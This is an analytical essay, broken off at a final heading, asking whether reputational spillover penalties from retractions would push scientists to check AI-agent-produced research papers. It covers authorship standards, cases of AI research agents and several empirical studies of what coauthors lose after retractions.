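# Coauthor spillover penalties as an incentive to check AI-generated research

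## Who answers for a paper that an AI agent produced

A coauthor spillover penalty is the loss of citations, output or standing that a scientist suffers for someone else's fault. It usually follows a retraction. A journal withdraws a paper because one author made up the data, and colleagues then cite the other authors less too, or think less of them. Some people hope that this risk gives scientists a reason to look at their coauthors' data before signing a paper.

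AI systems can now carry a study from the question to the finished manuscript, and the inference extends naturally to the scientists who put their names on such papers. They have careers to lose and the AI system does not, so perhaps they will check its work. Whether this is right depends partly on what putting a name on a paper commits a person to.

### What an author signs up to

In laboratory science, experienced readers can guess who did what from the order of the names. The first author is usually the doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher who ran most of the experiments and wrote the draft. The last author is usually the head of the laboratory, who secured the funding, helped shape the question and approved the result, often without running any experiments. The middle authors each contributed a part, such as a batch of samples or a statistical analysis, and may never have seen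 the raw data behind the rest. These customs vary by field, and mathematicians mostly list authors alphabetically.

Many journals look to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) for a formal standard of authorship. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires an author to meet all four of these conditions: contributing substantially to the design of the work or to the data and their interpretation, drafting the text or reviewing it critically, approving the final version, and agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work. General supervision of a research group or raising the funds does not by itself qualify anyone as an author.

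ICMJE defines being "accountable for all aspects" of a paper as agreeing to ensure that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part are properly investigated and answered. This is narrower than a duty to check everything, since it mostly commits authors to act after someone raises a question. Before publication, authors should know which coauthor is responsible for which part and have confidence in the integrity of their coauthors' contributions, but ICMJE does not say what that confidence must be based on. A middle author who trusted the first author's images in good faith, and later helped the journal investigate them, has arguably met all these requirements without ever opening the image files.

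### When a paper fails

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper. The paper normally stays online with a notice warning readers not to rely on it. Retraction Watch, a news site that keeps a database of retractions, had counted more than 66,000 by August 2026.

Journals retract both for misconduct and for honest error. Misconduct, in the definition that US federal agencies use, means fabrication (inventing data), falsification (altering data or procedures so that the record is wrong) or plagiarism. Honest error covers the mistakes that people make without meaning to deceive: a contaminated cell line, a bug in the analysis code, a wrong sign in the middle of a proof. One retraction can involve someone who faked a figure and several others who believed the figure. An author of a retracted paper whom nobody found responsible for the fault is an innocent coauthor. (The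 word is a little generous, since it does not imply that the person checked anything.)

Submitting unchecked AI output is hard to classify as either misconduct or honest error. A scientist who submits a paper with references that a chatbot invented probably did not intend to deceive anyone, but "honest error" seems too lenient a term for failing to check the references.

### What a research agent does

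A research agent is an AI system that carries out many steps of a study by itself, from running experiments to writing the paper. The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic collaborators described an early one in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025). Given a broad topic, the system proposes research ideas, searches the literature for earlier work on them, and writes and runs code for an experiment. It searches for a good experiment by building a tree in which each branching point is one version of the code with its results. It tries to repair versions that crash and spends more effort on those that do best. A managing component moves the work from a first working version to tuning, the main experiments, and finally ablations (runs that leave out one ingredient at a time to see what it contributed). The system then draws the figures, has a model that can read images critique them, and writes the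 manuscript.

A human can step in at any of these points, or at almost none. We call a paper agent-produced if a research agent did most of the work and humans sign it. Its supervising scientists are the people named as authors who directed or approved the work. They may have rerun the code and read the logs, or only skimmed the abstract before submitting, and the byline doesn't show which.

### Whose names, and who had checked

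Sakana tested its own system, *The AI Scientist-v2*, by submitting three manuscripts it had produced to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One scored above the average threshold for acceptance. Humans had chosen which manuscripts to submit, and their critical review of the three found faults, including wrong citations. The team withdrew the accepted paper before publication, as planned from the start, so it never entered the scientific record under anyone's name. Workshops also have a lower standard for acceptance than the main conference, and the team did not think any of the three would have been accepted there.

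By 2026 the results were much more significant. On 1 August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that, according to the company, each resolved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of who did what. An internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model, found the arguments for roughly $2,000 in computing at its public prices. Humans prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then formalised the proofs.

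Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step of the logic. A person still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it matches the problem mathematicians cared about, as *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), from the Italian site noze, emphasises. A human who signs such a paper can therefore leave most of the checking to a machine, but not this part, which requires knowing the original question. OpenAI published a statement on its responsibility to the mathematical community alongside the results. In it, the company acknowledged concerns about who is accountable for the correctness of AI-assisted work, according to Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*

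Proofs without that machine check are harder to trust. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems of First Proof, a challenge set by expert mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that correctness in such cases is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought at least five of the attempts were likely correct after experts had commented, but one attempt it had earlier been confident about turned out to be wrong.

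On 6 October 2026, OpenAI put 722 mathematics manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, into a public repository. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it judged significant enough. Nearly all of them came from a single agent responding to a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which relies on Scientific American for this. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* mentions as an exception that humans edited one prominent write-up, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it more readable.

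About 42% of OpenAI's main results came with a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished articles and warned that results without a formal verification could contain errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification.

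Errors surfaced within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October and revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument of one withdrawn manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. No journal had published any of the manuscripts, so the withdrawals were not formal retractions. Accounts differ on who caught the mistake. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae, following Scientific American, credits outside experts. The difference matters because an internal audit after release is a different safeguard from one before release, and both differ from relying on outside readers to find errors.

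Outside readers struggled with the manuscripts. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty close to his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one with a formal verification. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

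OpenAI answered for the batch as a company. It posted the corrections, and Dan Roberts, who leads research there, confirmed the withdrawals on X. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes a different arrangement that the company tried for a later set of results. OpenAI seeks no academic credit for what its models found. Groups of outside experts examine and explain some of the results, get credit for their own write-ups, and are responsible for making sure that earlier researchers are credited.

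None of these cases quite fits the inference about coauthors. A company that releases hundreds of manuscripts as raw data risks something different from what a postdoctoral researcher risks with one bad paper. A closer match is a scientist who submits an ordinary paper that includes an agent's work, and such papers may already be fairly common in mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of mathematics preprints on the arXiv server acknowledged AI use in August 2026, against 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Even the 6% were not necessarily produced by agents in the strict sense, but the count relies on authors disclosing their AI use, so it may be too low.

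### Why the agent cannot be the author

The bodies that set publishing standards have ruled out listing an AI agent as an author and letting it carry responsibility for its part of a paper. ICMJE (2026) updated its recommendations in January and added a section on AI. ICMJE's current *Use of AI by Authors* states that chatbots and other AI-assisted tools should not be authors because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". It holds humans responsible for any submitted material that involved such tools and states that they should carefully review and edit the output. Failing to disclose the use of AI may count as misconduct in some circumstances. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* also makes humans "ultimately responsible" for the accuracy of AI-assisted content.

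The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers across many fields, has held since February 2023 that AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". Because they are not legal entities, they also cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright licence. COPE's statement, as quoted by Oklahoma State University Library, makes authors fully responsible for their manuscript, "even those parts produced by an AI tool", and liable for any breach of publication ethics. The publications committee of the American Mathematical Society has also adopted the statement, according to the society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, so it applies to mathematicians who publish with the society.

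In one respect this is harsher than the treatment of human teamwork. An author whose colleague made a figure can name that colleague as responsible for it, and ICMJE expects authors to know who is responsible for which part. When an agent did the work, some human on the byline is responsible for it, even if that person could not have done it or followed it.

ICMJE's first condition for authorship requires a substantial contribution to the design or the data. Someone who typed one prompt and approved the output might well fail this condition, and the paper would then have no rightful author. ICMJE does not address this case, and in practice somebody signs as the author anyway.

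### The argument in four premises

These rules settle who is responsible, but a rule of responsibility does not by itself make anyone read a proof. The hope is that reputation does the rest. Set out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. When a paper fails, its coauthors lose citations or standing, including those who were not at fault.
2. The loss falls on people who were able to check the work.
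3. The prospect of the loss makes them check.
4. The same holds for a scientist who signs an agent's paper.

If all four are true, supervising scientists will check agent-produced papers more than they would if failure had no consequences for them. This would not require a new punishment, such as the ban arXiv has introduced for authors who submit unchecked AI output.

Researchers can test the first premise, about what happens after a retraction, by comparing the careers or citations of innocent coauthors with those of similar scientists who had no retraction. The second premise is about who bears the loss. A statistician may face a large penalty for someone else's faked microscope images and still be unable to check for them, because the raw images are on another person's computer.

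The third premise moves from losses to behaviour. Checking here means examining the work in a way that could find a fault and stop or change the paper. Its opposite, rubber-stamping, means approving the paper without such an examination. A scientist who fears a spillover penalty might check more, but might also choose coauthors with better reputations or leave a name off a doubtful paper. Those last two responses may be sensible, but they are not what the premise claims.

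The fourth premise extends this pattern to collaboration with an AI agent. The person who signs the paper can still lose their reputation, but the agent has no reputation of its own. It can also produce manuscripts faster than anyone can read them, and when one fails, the human is the only party colleagues can blame.

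## What coauthors lose when a paper is retracted

The first premise is that innocent coauthors lose out when a paper fails. To test it, researchers have to separate the damage done by the retraction from changes that would have happened anyway, such as doctoral students taking jobs in hospitals or companies, laboratories losing grants, and old papers going out of date. They also have to choose which kind of loss to count, and the evidence is much better for some kinds than for others.

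### Why old papers make a good test

Suppose a biologist's coauthor is found to have faked data, and colleagues then cite her new papers less. Her reputation may have suffered. Her new papers may also be worse, for example because she lost her own data along with his, spent a year answering an investigation, or moved to a weaker laboratory.

Citations to the papers she published before the retraction avoid most of this problem because the content of those papers is fixed. If colleagues start citing a sound 2009 paper of hers less after an unrelated one is retracted in 2012, it is probably because their opinion of her has fallen.

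But old papers are cited less as they age, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the retraction's effect. Researchers usually correct for this with a method called difference-in-differences, in which they take the change in citations for the affected scientists and subtract the change for similar scientists who had no retraction.

For example, suppose that the prior work of an innocent coauthor drew 50 citations a year before the retraction and 40 a year after it. Over the same period, the old papers of matched scientists went from 50 to 45. Then the effect is

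(40 − 50) − (45 − 50) = −10 − (−5) = −5.

The retraction reduced citations by five a year, and age accounts for the other five lost. In proportional terms, the affected papers kept 80% of their citations and the matched papers kept 90%. Since 0.80 / 0.90 is about 0.89, the retraction reduced citations by about 11%.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the retraction. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in the years before. Similar earlier trends are reassuring but not conclusive. If people whose coauthors cheat tend to work in badly run laboratories, their careers might have gone worse even if nobody had discovered the cheating.

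### Citations

Hussinger and Pellens, in *Guilt by association*, applied this method to a guilty scientist's past collaborators who had no part in the misconduct. They started from 36 misconduct cases that the US Office of Research Integrity published between 1993 and 2008. This office oversees misconduct investigations in research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and other public health agencies. For each case, they looked up everyone who had published with the guilty scientist in the previous five years. They removed anyone who had worked on the affected research, and ignored all papers written jointly with the guilty scientist. This left 856 collaborators.

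To find comparable scientists, the researchers matched a grant behind each affected paper to another grant from the same NIH institute, of a similar type, year and duration. They then picked a random author from a paper funded by the second grant and used that person's past collaborators as controls, 1,149 in total.

After the office published its findings, the past collaborators' citations per paper fell by 7.7% relative to the controls, or by 8.6% after adjustment for career length and earlier citation record. A past collaborator's papers from an average year had gathered 274 citations by late 2014, so the loss is roughly two dozen citations for each year's work. The same kind of model gave a fall of 39% for the guilty scientists, but this estimate was unstable because there were few of them.

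Researchers may stop citing a scientist who did nothing wrong but once worked with a fraudster. Hussinger and Pellens explain this as stigma by mere association, and compare it to Hollywood during the Red Scare, when actors lost film roles because they had once worked with someone who was later blacklisted. They also think the reaction can be rational, because researchers can't verify most of what they cite and so rely on reputation, and having worked with a fraudster may look like a bad sign.

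The estimate should be treated with some caution because the main analysis compares different papers before and after the scandal, and their quality could have changed. It counts all the citations that each year's papers had gathered by late 2014. But papers published shortly before the scandal kept collecting citations after it, so part of the damage is counted in the "before" period, which makes the estimate too small.

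As a further check, Hussinger and Pellens counted the citations each scientist received in each year, regardless of when the cited paper was published. Three of the four versions showed almost no effect. The fourth, which compares each scientist with their own past, showed a 9% fall. They trust this version most because it removes fixed differences in ability between people. That is a sensible reason, but the result would be more convincing if it didn't depend on which version is used.

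The timing is also a slight problem, because the past collaborators were already 14% below the controls in the year before the findings came out. Two and three years before, the groups were indistinguishable, as they should be. Rumours may explain the early gap, since an investigation takes about half a year and colleagues often hear about it. When the researchers moved the starting point a year earlier, the estimated loss rose to 11.3%.

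Scientists who work together also usually work on similar topics. When fraud discredits a line of research, everyone in it may lose citations, even if nobody thinks less of them personally. The controls came from the same NIH institute, but an institute covers a field as broad as cancer, so matching on it cannot rule this out.

The researchers call their figures upper limits because NIH grant holders are a select group. The loss fell mostly on collaborators who had few citations to begin with.

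In *Costly Collaborations*, Mongeon and Larivière (2014) studied people closer to the fault, those who had coauthored the retracted papers themselves. Their sample was 293 biomedical papers retracted between 1996 and 2006, 179 for misconduct and 114 for error. They used retraction notices, an earlier dataset and web searches to identify the authors responsible, whom they excluded. For 20 misconduct papers they could not tell who was responsible, so they excluded all 66 authors. They drew 1,862 controls from randomly chosen papers in the same issue of the same journal with the same number of authors. They followed both groups for five years before and five years after the retraction.

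The citation results from this study are fairly weak. After a retraction for misconduct, the median citation rate of innocent coauthors fell by 17.6%, against 7.5% for the controls, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. After a retraction for error, it rose by 2.0%, so these coauthors did better than the controls. Both figures compare coauthors' papers from before the retraction with their papers from after it, so they mix reputation with the quality of the new work. They also leave out everyone who had stopped publishing, who may well have been hit hardest.

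So past collaborators probably lose some citations after misconduct, perhaps a tenth or a little less. There is no sign here of a loss for innocent coauthors after an honest error.

### Output

The losses in output are much larger. Mongeon and Larivière counted each person's papers per year, scaled to that person's own average so that prolific authors would not dominate. The table shows how the median changed from the five years before the retraction to the five years after.

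| Position on the paper | After misconduct | After error | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | −65.2% | −35.5% | 0% |
| Middle author | −50.0% | −44.2% | −25.0% |
| Last author | −46.7% | −23.5% | −17.4% |
| All positions | −50.0% | −39.2% | −18.3% |

The output of middle authors fell by about half after a retraction for misconduct, but the controls, middle authors on ordinary papers, also lost a quarter of theirs. Many middle authors are students or technicians who appear on a few papers and then do something else. Subtracting the controls' losses leaves a gap of about 25 percentage points for middle authors after misconduct, 29 for last authors and 65 for first authors. Subtracting medians in this way is only a rough version of difference-in-differences. The figure for first authors is based on just 45 people, presumably because the first author is so often the one who cheated.

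For last authors, the fall after an error was not statistically distinguishable from that of the controls. The preprint marks the fall for middle authors after an error as significant in its table but describes it as not significant in its text.

The column for errors also isn't directly comparable to the column for misconduct, because investigations usually name the person who committed fraud, while retraction notices for errors rarely name anyone. Mongeon and Larivière could identify a responsible author for only 5 of the 114 papers retracted for error, so almost everyone on the other papers stayed in the sample, including whoever had made the mistake. Part of the 39.2% fall is therefore a penalty for one's own error, and the spillover onto innocent coauthors could be smaller.

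The fall in output among a retracted paper's coauthors may come from losing work, funding or a workplace rather than reputation. Hussinger and Pellens found that past collaborators lost citations but did not publish less, though the two groups differ in many other ways. A postdoctoral researcher may have spent three years on a project that built on the faked result. If the head of her laboratory faked it, she may lose her funding and workplace too. Many of the doctoral dissertations supervised by the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel needed reassessment because they used data he had made up.

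The source of a coauthor's loss hardly matters to whether it works as an incentive. Someone who might lose three years of work has a reason to check the data, whatever her colleagues would think of her. But the source does affect whether the incentive carries over to research agents. When an agent invents a result, the scientist who signed the paper may lose the project and some reputation, but no supervisor is fired and no laboratory closes because of it, and the agent is still available. A supervising scientist may therefore face a smaller loss than the output figures for human teams suggest, even if colleagues are just as unforgiving.

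### Leaving publishing

Some of these authors stopped publishing altogether. Mongeon and Larivière found no papers in the five years after the retraction for 27.6% of innocent coauthors in misconduct cases and 20.3% in error cases, against 12.1% of controls. (Of the 79 authors found responsible for misconduct, 45 published nothing.)

The preprint is inconsistent about the share of controls without later papers. It gives the share as 12.1%, but it also lists 358 such controls out of 1,862, which is 19.2%. The 12.1% figure is more likely to be correct. Another table shows that only 266 controls dropped out for having no papers either before or after the retraction, so 358 cannot be right, and the separate percentages for first, middle and last authors average out to 12.1%. If 19.2% were correct, the gap for misconduct would still be about eight points, but the gap for errors would almost vanish.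 The total number of coauthors also varies, from 1,038 in the introduction to 1,123 in the abstract. These inconsistencies don't overturn the main result, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, studied retractions on a much larger scale by linking the Retraction Watch database to a catalogue of about 263 million publications. This gave them 4,578 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015, with 14,579 authors. They excluded anyone with more than one retraction, which removed most serial fraudsters. They treated an author as having left publishing after their last known paper, or at the start of an unusually long gap. The data ran until 2020.

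Their most striking figure is that, among authors who had left publishing by 2020, about 45.9% left around the time of the retraction, meaning in the same year or the year before. This is easy to misread as a share of all authors, and the paper's summary words it loosely. Most authors had not left, and the 45.9% comes to 2,400 people, or 16.5% of the whole sample. Another 1,837 had stopped publishing at least two years before the retraction, so it can hardly have caused them to leave.

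Even the 16.5% does not measure the effect of retraction, because many young authors leave science anyway. The authors who left around the time of the retraction had been publishing for two and a half years on average, with fewer than five papers each, while those who stayed or left later had been publishing for more than thirteen years. If a student's only paper came out in March and the journal retracted it in November, her last publication falls in the year of the retraction, whatever her reasons for leaving.

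To isolate the effect of retraction, Memon and colleagues therefore matched 2,743 of the authors with people who had no retraction but had the same gender, discipline and institution rank, and the same number of papers and collaborators in their first year of publishing. Each match had also published a paper in the year the later-retracted paper appeared, and had a similar record by then. The student in the example would be compared with someone who also published that year and had the same chance to continue. Authors with a retraction stopped publishing earlier than their matches, and the gap was wider for retractions that drew a lot of attention online. Three quarters of the papers drew none in the six months before and after the retraction.

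The researchers also modeled when people leave, using only authors who had a retraction at some point. The model compares authors whose retraction had already happened with those whose retraction was still to come. Its coefficient implies that the chance of leaving in a given year was more than five times as high after the retraction. This estimate is probably too high, because authors appear in the data only if they kept publishing at least until the paper that was later retracted, so nobody in the sample could have left before then. The matched comparison does not have this problem and is the better evidence.

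The matched comparison is limited as evidence about innocent coauthors, because Memon and colleagues did not separate them from the authors at fault. Some of the people who left had faked their data, and their universities may have dismissed them. Mongeon and Larivière did separate the two groups, but with far fewer people and looser matching. Together, the two studies make it likely that some innocent coauthors leave science because of a retraction, particularly after misconduct. It is hard to say how many, because the best available figure, the 15-point gap in the smaller study, comes from a few hundred people in one field.

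### Whether colleagues stop working with them

Most of the evidence suggests that scientists don't have trouble finding collaborators after a coauthor's fault leads to a retraction, although one would expect them to if colleagues shunned them for it. Mongeon and Larivière found no change in the number of authors, institutions or countries on the papers that coauthors wrote after the retraction. However, these numbers measure the size and spread of a team, and they could stay the same even if a scientist's best colleagues left and other people replaced them.

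Sharma and Mukherjee (2023), in *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network*, also report that stigma rarely altered the networks of authors with retractions. They compared 24,209 such authors, from 5,972 retracted papers, with more than two million of their collaborators who had never had a retraction. Those with a retraction averaged about 25 direct collaborators, compared with about 20 for those without, and the difference persisted over the decades.

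This is weak evidence that retraction does no harm. The comparison is by year of publication rather than before and after each retraction. A scientist with a retraction in 2015 is counted in the retracted group for 1995 too, when nobody had reason to avoid him. If half his collaborators stopped working with him in 2016, the averages would hardly change. Scientists without retractions also seem to be included only through papers they wrote with someone from the retracted group, which would undercount their collaborators.

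Memon and colleagues used a better design. They matched 2,348 authors who kept publishing after a retraction with similar authors without one who also kept publishing. Over the next five years, the authors with a retraction kept more of their old collaborators (9.8 against 7.5 on average) and gained many more new ones (45 against 27). The old collaborators they kept were somewhat less senior and had published less, while the new ones were cited more.

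Authors who stay in science after a retraction are probably an unusual group, since a retraction itself is unlikely to improve anyone's network. Perhaps those with few allies had already left, while the matched group had no comparable losses. Memon and colleagues suggest that some authors work harder to find collaborators to make up for the damage, and that colleagues may support people they believe made an honest mistake. In any case, general ostracism looks unlikely, at least for authors who stay in science.

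### Grants and jobs

Young scientists probably worry most about grants, promotions and hiring, but none of these four studies measured them. Leaving publishing is a poor proxy for these, because it includes a doctor who goes back to full-time clinical work and a chemist who joins a company, though neither may regret it. The studies would also miss a scientist who kept publishing but was passed over for a professorship because a committee member remembered the scandal.

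Hussinger and Pellens recount that after two retractions for misconduct in 2014, the Center for Developmental Biology in Kobe, Japan, changed its director and lost 40% of its budget, and half of its laboratories closed, merged or moved. Many of the people affected must have had no part in either paper. According to Mongeon and Larivière, when it emerged that the physicist Hendrik Schön had forged his results, some of the students and postdoctoral researchers who had been trying to build on them gave up on research. They had lost years of work, though they had never been his coauthors.

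Hussinger and Pellens describe a survey that points to milder consequences. Scientists whom investigators had cleared of misconduct reported limited long-term effects overall, though their health and self-esteem had suffered. But most coauthors never get a formal exoneration, and the scandals became famous partly because the damage was so great, so we can't learn much from either the survey or the scandals about an ordinary coauthor's chance of losing a job.

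### Beyond biomedicine

Two of the studies that found losses, one by Mongeon and Larivière and one by Hussinger and Pellens, looked only at biomedical research. Memon and colleagues covered all fields, but 63% of the authors they studied worked in biology or medicine and only about 1% worked outside science and engineering. They also excluded mass retractions, such as the thousands of papers that the engineering publisher IEEE withdrew in bulk. This was reasonable because those retractions often had little to do with any one paper's content. But as a result, engineering and computing conferences, where agent-produced papers have already appeared, are less represented in the results than in the retraction database.

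The results may carry over to other laboratory sciences, where large teams also divide the work and readers have to take the raw data on trust. They are harder to apply to mathematics, where teams are usually small and a failed proof is more often an honest error than a fraud. The evidence for a spillover penalty is weakest for honest errors. Hussinger and Pellens argue that scientists rely on reputation because checking other people's results takes too much time and money. If they are right, the penalty should be smaller in fields where a reader can check the work from the paper alone, and smaller still where a computer has already verified the proof.

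## How blame is divided among the authors of a retracted paper

Spillover penalties can only encourage checking if they fall on people who could have checked. Outsiders often find it hard to tell who those people were. In *The Career Effects of Scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015) studied 376 faculty members at US medical schools who had a paper retracted, and could establish from public documents that 24 of them were clearly to blame. When the cause was an honest mistake, the documents never singled out one team member.

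So colleagues mostly have to guess who did what. In 1968 the sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote that when a team does well, colleagues assume the famous member did the important part, and the others get less credit than they deserve. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have plenty receive more. When a team does badly, colleagues might blame the famous author because she was in charge, or they might doubt that she made the mistake and suspect the postdoctoral researcher instead.

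### Eminent and ordinary authors

*The Retraction Penalty* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2013) measured which of these happens. It covered 376 retracted papers written by teams, with 976 authors whose earlier work the researchers could trace. (Both studies have a count of 376 by coincidence.) None of these authors had a second retraction, so readers couldn't single out a repeat offender. The study also left out papers whose authors had reported the fault themselves, because the researchers had previously found that such authors lose no citations.

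They then matched each author's prior work with papers from the same field and year that had drawn citations at almost the same pace up to the retraction. They ranked authors mainly by h-index, which is 20 for someone who has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. After the retraction, the prior work of ordinary authors drew 10.0% fewer citations a year than the matched papers. For the top tenth of authors by h-index, it drew 2.1% fewer. When the researchers ranked authors within their own teams, the one with the highest h-index lost 3.7% and the others lost 11.1%.

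*The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2018) revises the analysis in the working paper. This manuscript, which became a 2019 article in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*, covers 276 retractions and 732 authors because its sample of retractions ends in 2009 instead of 2011. An author of average standing lost 10.8%, and the loss shrank by 2.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of h-index above the average. The top author on each team lost about 4.6%, compared with 11.2% for the rest. These estimates are close to those in the working paper.

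The evidence that the top author does better became weaker in the revised version. In the working paper, the researchers had treated each old paper and its matches as a separate piece of evidence. In the revision, they allowed for the possibility that the citations of everyone on a retracted paper move together, which is more realistic and makes the estimates less certain. The gap between the top author and the rest is then significant only at the 10% level, and it isn't significant even at that level when authors are ranked by number of papers. Comparing the top two authors with the others gives a wider gap, 5.5% against 14.3% when ranked by h-index. I trust the direction of these results more than their exact size.

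The researchers also asked whether it matters who else is on the paper. The table shows the change in citations that their 2018 estimates imply. Authors count as eminent if they are in the top tenth by h-index.

| | Best coauthor is ordinary | Best coauthor is eminent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary author | −8.8% | −14.4% |
| Eminent author | −4.6% | +0.9% |

Ordinary authors do worst when they share the paper with someone eminent. Jin and colleagues call this the reverse Matthew effect, in which a great reputation protects its owner and the blame shifts to the rest of the team. However, they tested each group only against eminent authors with eminent coauthors. The claim that an eminent coauthor makes things worse for an ordinary author depends on the difference between −8.8% and −14.4%, and they report no test of that difference. It is somewhat reassuring that the difference is in the same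 direction when they measure eminence by papers or by total citations.

Coauthors with no publication record have the opposite effect. In the working paper, each such coauthor cut the established authors' loss by about 1%. The revised version uses the share of newcomers on the team instead, and there mainly ordinary authors benefit. An ordinary author whose coauthors were all newcomers would lose 88% less than one with no newcomer coauthors. For eminent authors, whose losses were small anyway, the effect is small and uncertain.

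This method cannot show whether newcomers take the blame, because someone with no earlier papers has no earlier citations to lose. The retracted papers had 5.9 authors on average, so the 732 authors in the revised sample are fewer than half of the people who signed them. A doctoral student whose first paper was retracted would not appear in the table, though she may have suffered more than anyone in it.

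The sample also includes whoever was at fault. If the less eminent authors made most of the mistakes, and people in the field had heard about it, then part of those authors' larger loss is ordinary blame rather than spillover.

### Whether blame follows the work

Eminent authors may lose so little for a more charitable reason. The head of a laboratory usually leaves the experiments and analysis to others, so readers may reasonably think the fault lay in someone else's work. If that is the reason, blame would fall at least roughly on the people who did the work, who would often be close to the data.

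Jin and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first took account of whether someone was the first, middle or last author. This barely changed the results, and position itself had no detectable effect. (The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, so this is only weak evidence that position doesn't matter.)

They then compared each author's standing when the paper came out with their standing when the journal retracted it. The division of labour depends on standing at publication, but on two of the three measures it was standing at retraction that protected people. Authors who became eminent only after doing the work lost little or nothing, although their tasks on the paper were presumably those of ordinary authors. Readers seem to judge authors much more by their current reputation, which is easy to look up, than by what they did.

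This is a problem for the second premise, because the head of a laboratory has more power than a postdoctoral researcher to arrange a check, but less to lose in citations. She can demand the raw data from anyone on the team and hold a paper back until she has seen them. A postdoctoral researcher can check his own part, but may find it hard to audit a colleague's, and harder still to audit his employer's.

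Spillover penalties may disappear, or even reverse, when the culprit is obvious. The researchers looked separately at authors who had several papers retracted with different teams, which made them the only name common to all the papers. Citations to these authors' prior work fell by about 11%, while citations to their coauthors' prior work rose by about 16%, perhaps because the scandal drew attention to people whom nobody suspected. Eminence made no measurable difference to either group, as one would expect if readers rely on reputation only when they are unsure whom to blame.

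That result comes from only 61 authors, and it seems to conflict with the loss that Hussinger and Pellens found among past collaborators of scientists whom a federal office had named as guilty. Perhaps having merely worked with a fraudster looks worse in biomedicine than elsewhere, or one of the estimates is wrong. Still, if readers can blame one party entirely, they may not penalize the others, which matters a great deal when one party is an AI.

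### Eminent scientists after misconduct

Azoulay and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They compared their 376 faculty members with 759 others who had published in the same issues of the same journals, and again counted citations to prior work. They excluded prior papers on the same narrow topic as the retracted one, so that they would not mistake the collapse of a line of research for a loss of personal reputation. The remaining papers still lost about 10% of their citations.

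Citations fell by 17.6% after retractions for misconduct and by 8.2% after retractions for honest mistakes. Eminent scientists, defined as the top quarter by citations or by NIH funding, fared about as well as others after a mistake but lost more than less distinguished faculty members after misconduct. The statistical tests support the claim that eminent scientists lose more after misconduct than after a mistake, but the evidence that they lose more than others after misconduct is less firm. The paper's figure of "almost 20%" for misconduct seems to refer to all the authors in misconduct cases, though it can be misread as the loss of eminent scientists alone.

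Eminent authors can lose less, as Jin and colleagues found, and also lose more, because the two groups of researchers compared different people. In an invented example, a famous laboratory and an obscure one each have a fraud scandal. The famous laboratory's head loses 18% of her citations and her postdoctoral researcher loses 25%. In the obscure laboratory, the head loses 10% and his postdoctoral researcher loses 15%. Someone who compares authors on the same paper will find that the senior one loses less, but someone who compares the two heads will find that the more famous one loses more.

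Azoulay and colleagues made the comparison between heads, or something close to it. They had dropped everyone who was still a trainee at the time, so their sample consists of established scientists, often the ones who ran the laboratory. Jin and colleagues included anyone with an earlier paper. (Even their comparison is only roughly one within teams. They pooled the top authors from all the papers and compared them with everyone else, and did not estimate a separate gap for each team.)

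The studies also cover different cases. Jin and colleagues excluded anyone with more than one retraction, which removed many of the worst frauds. Azoulay and colleagues included these people, but found broadly the same pattern when they removed authors whose retractions spanned several years.

For a supervising scientist, the comparison between heads is usually more useful than the comparison within teams. If she is the only human on the paper, readers have no junior colleague to suspect in her place, so they will compare her with other scientists who put their names on agents' work. If she signs with two doctoral students, the comparison within teams becomes relevant again, because readers could suspect the students instead.

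It matters a lot whether colleagues see unchecked AI output as misconduct or as a mistake, since in the medical schools the penalty for misconduct was about twice as large. Eminent scientists have the most reason to care, because their reputations seem to protect them fairly well when they are accused of a mistake but badly when they are accused of cheating.

### How one retraction changes an opinion

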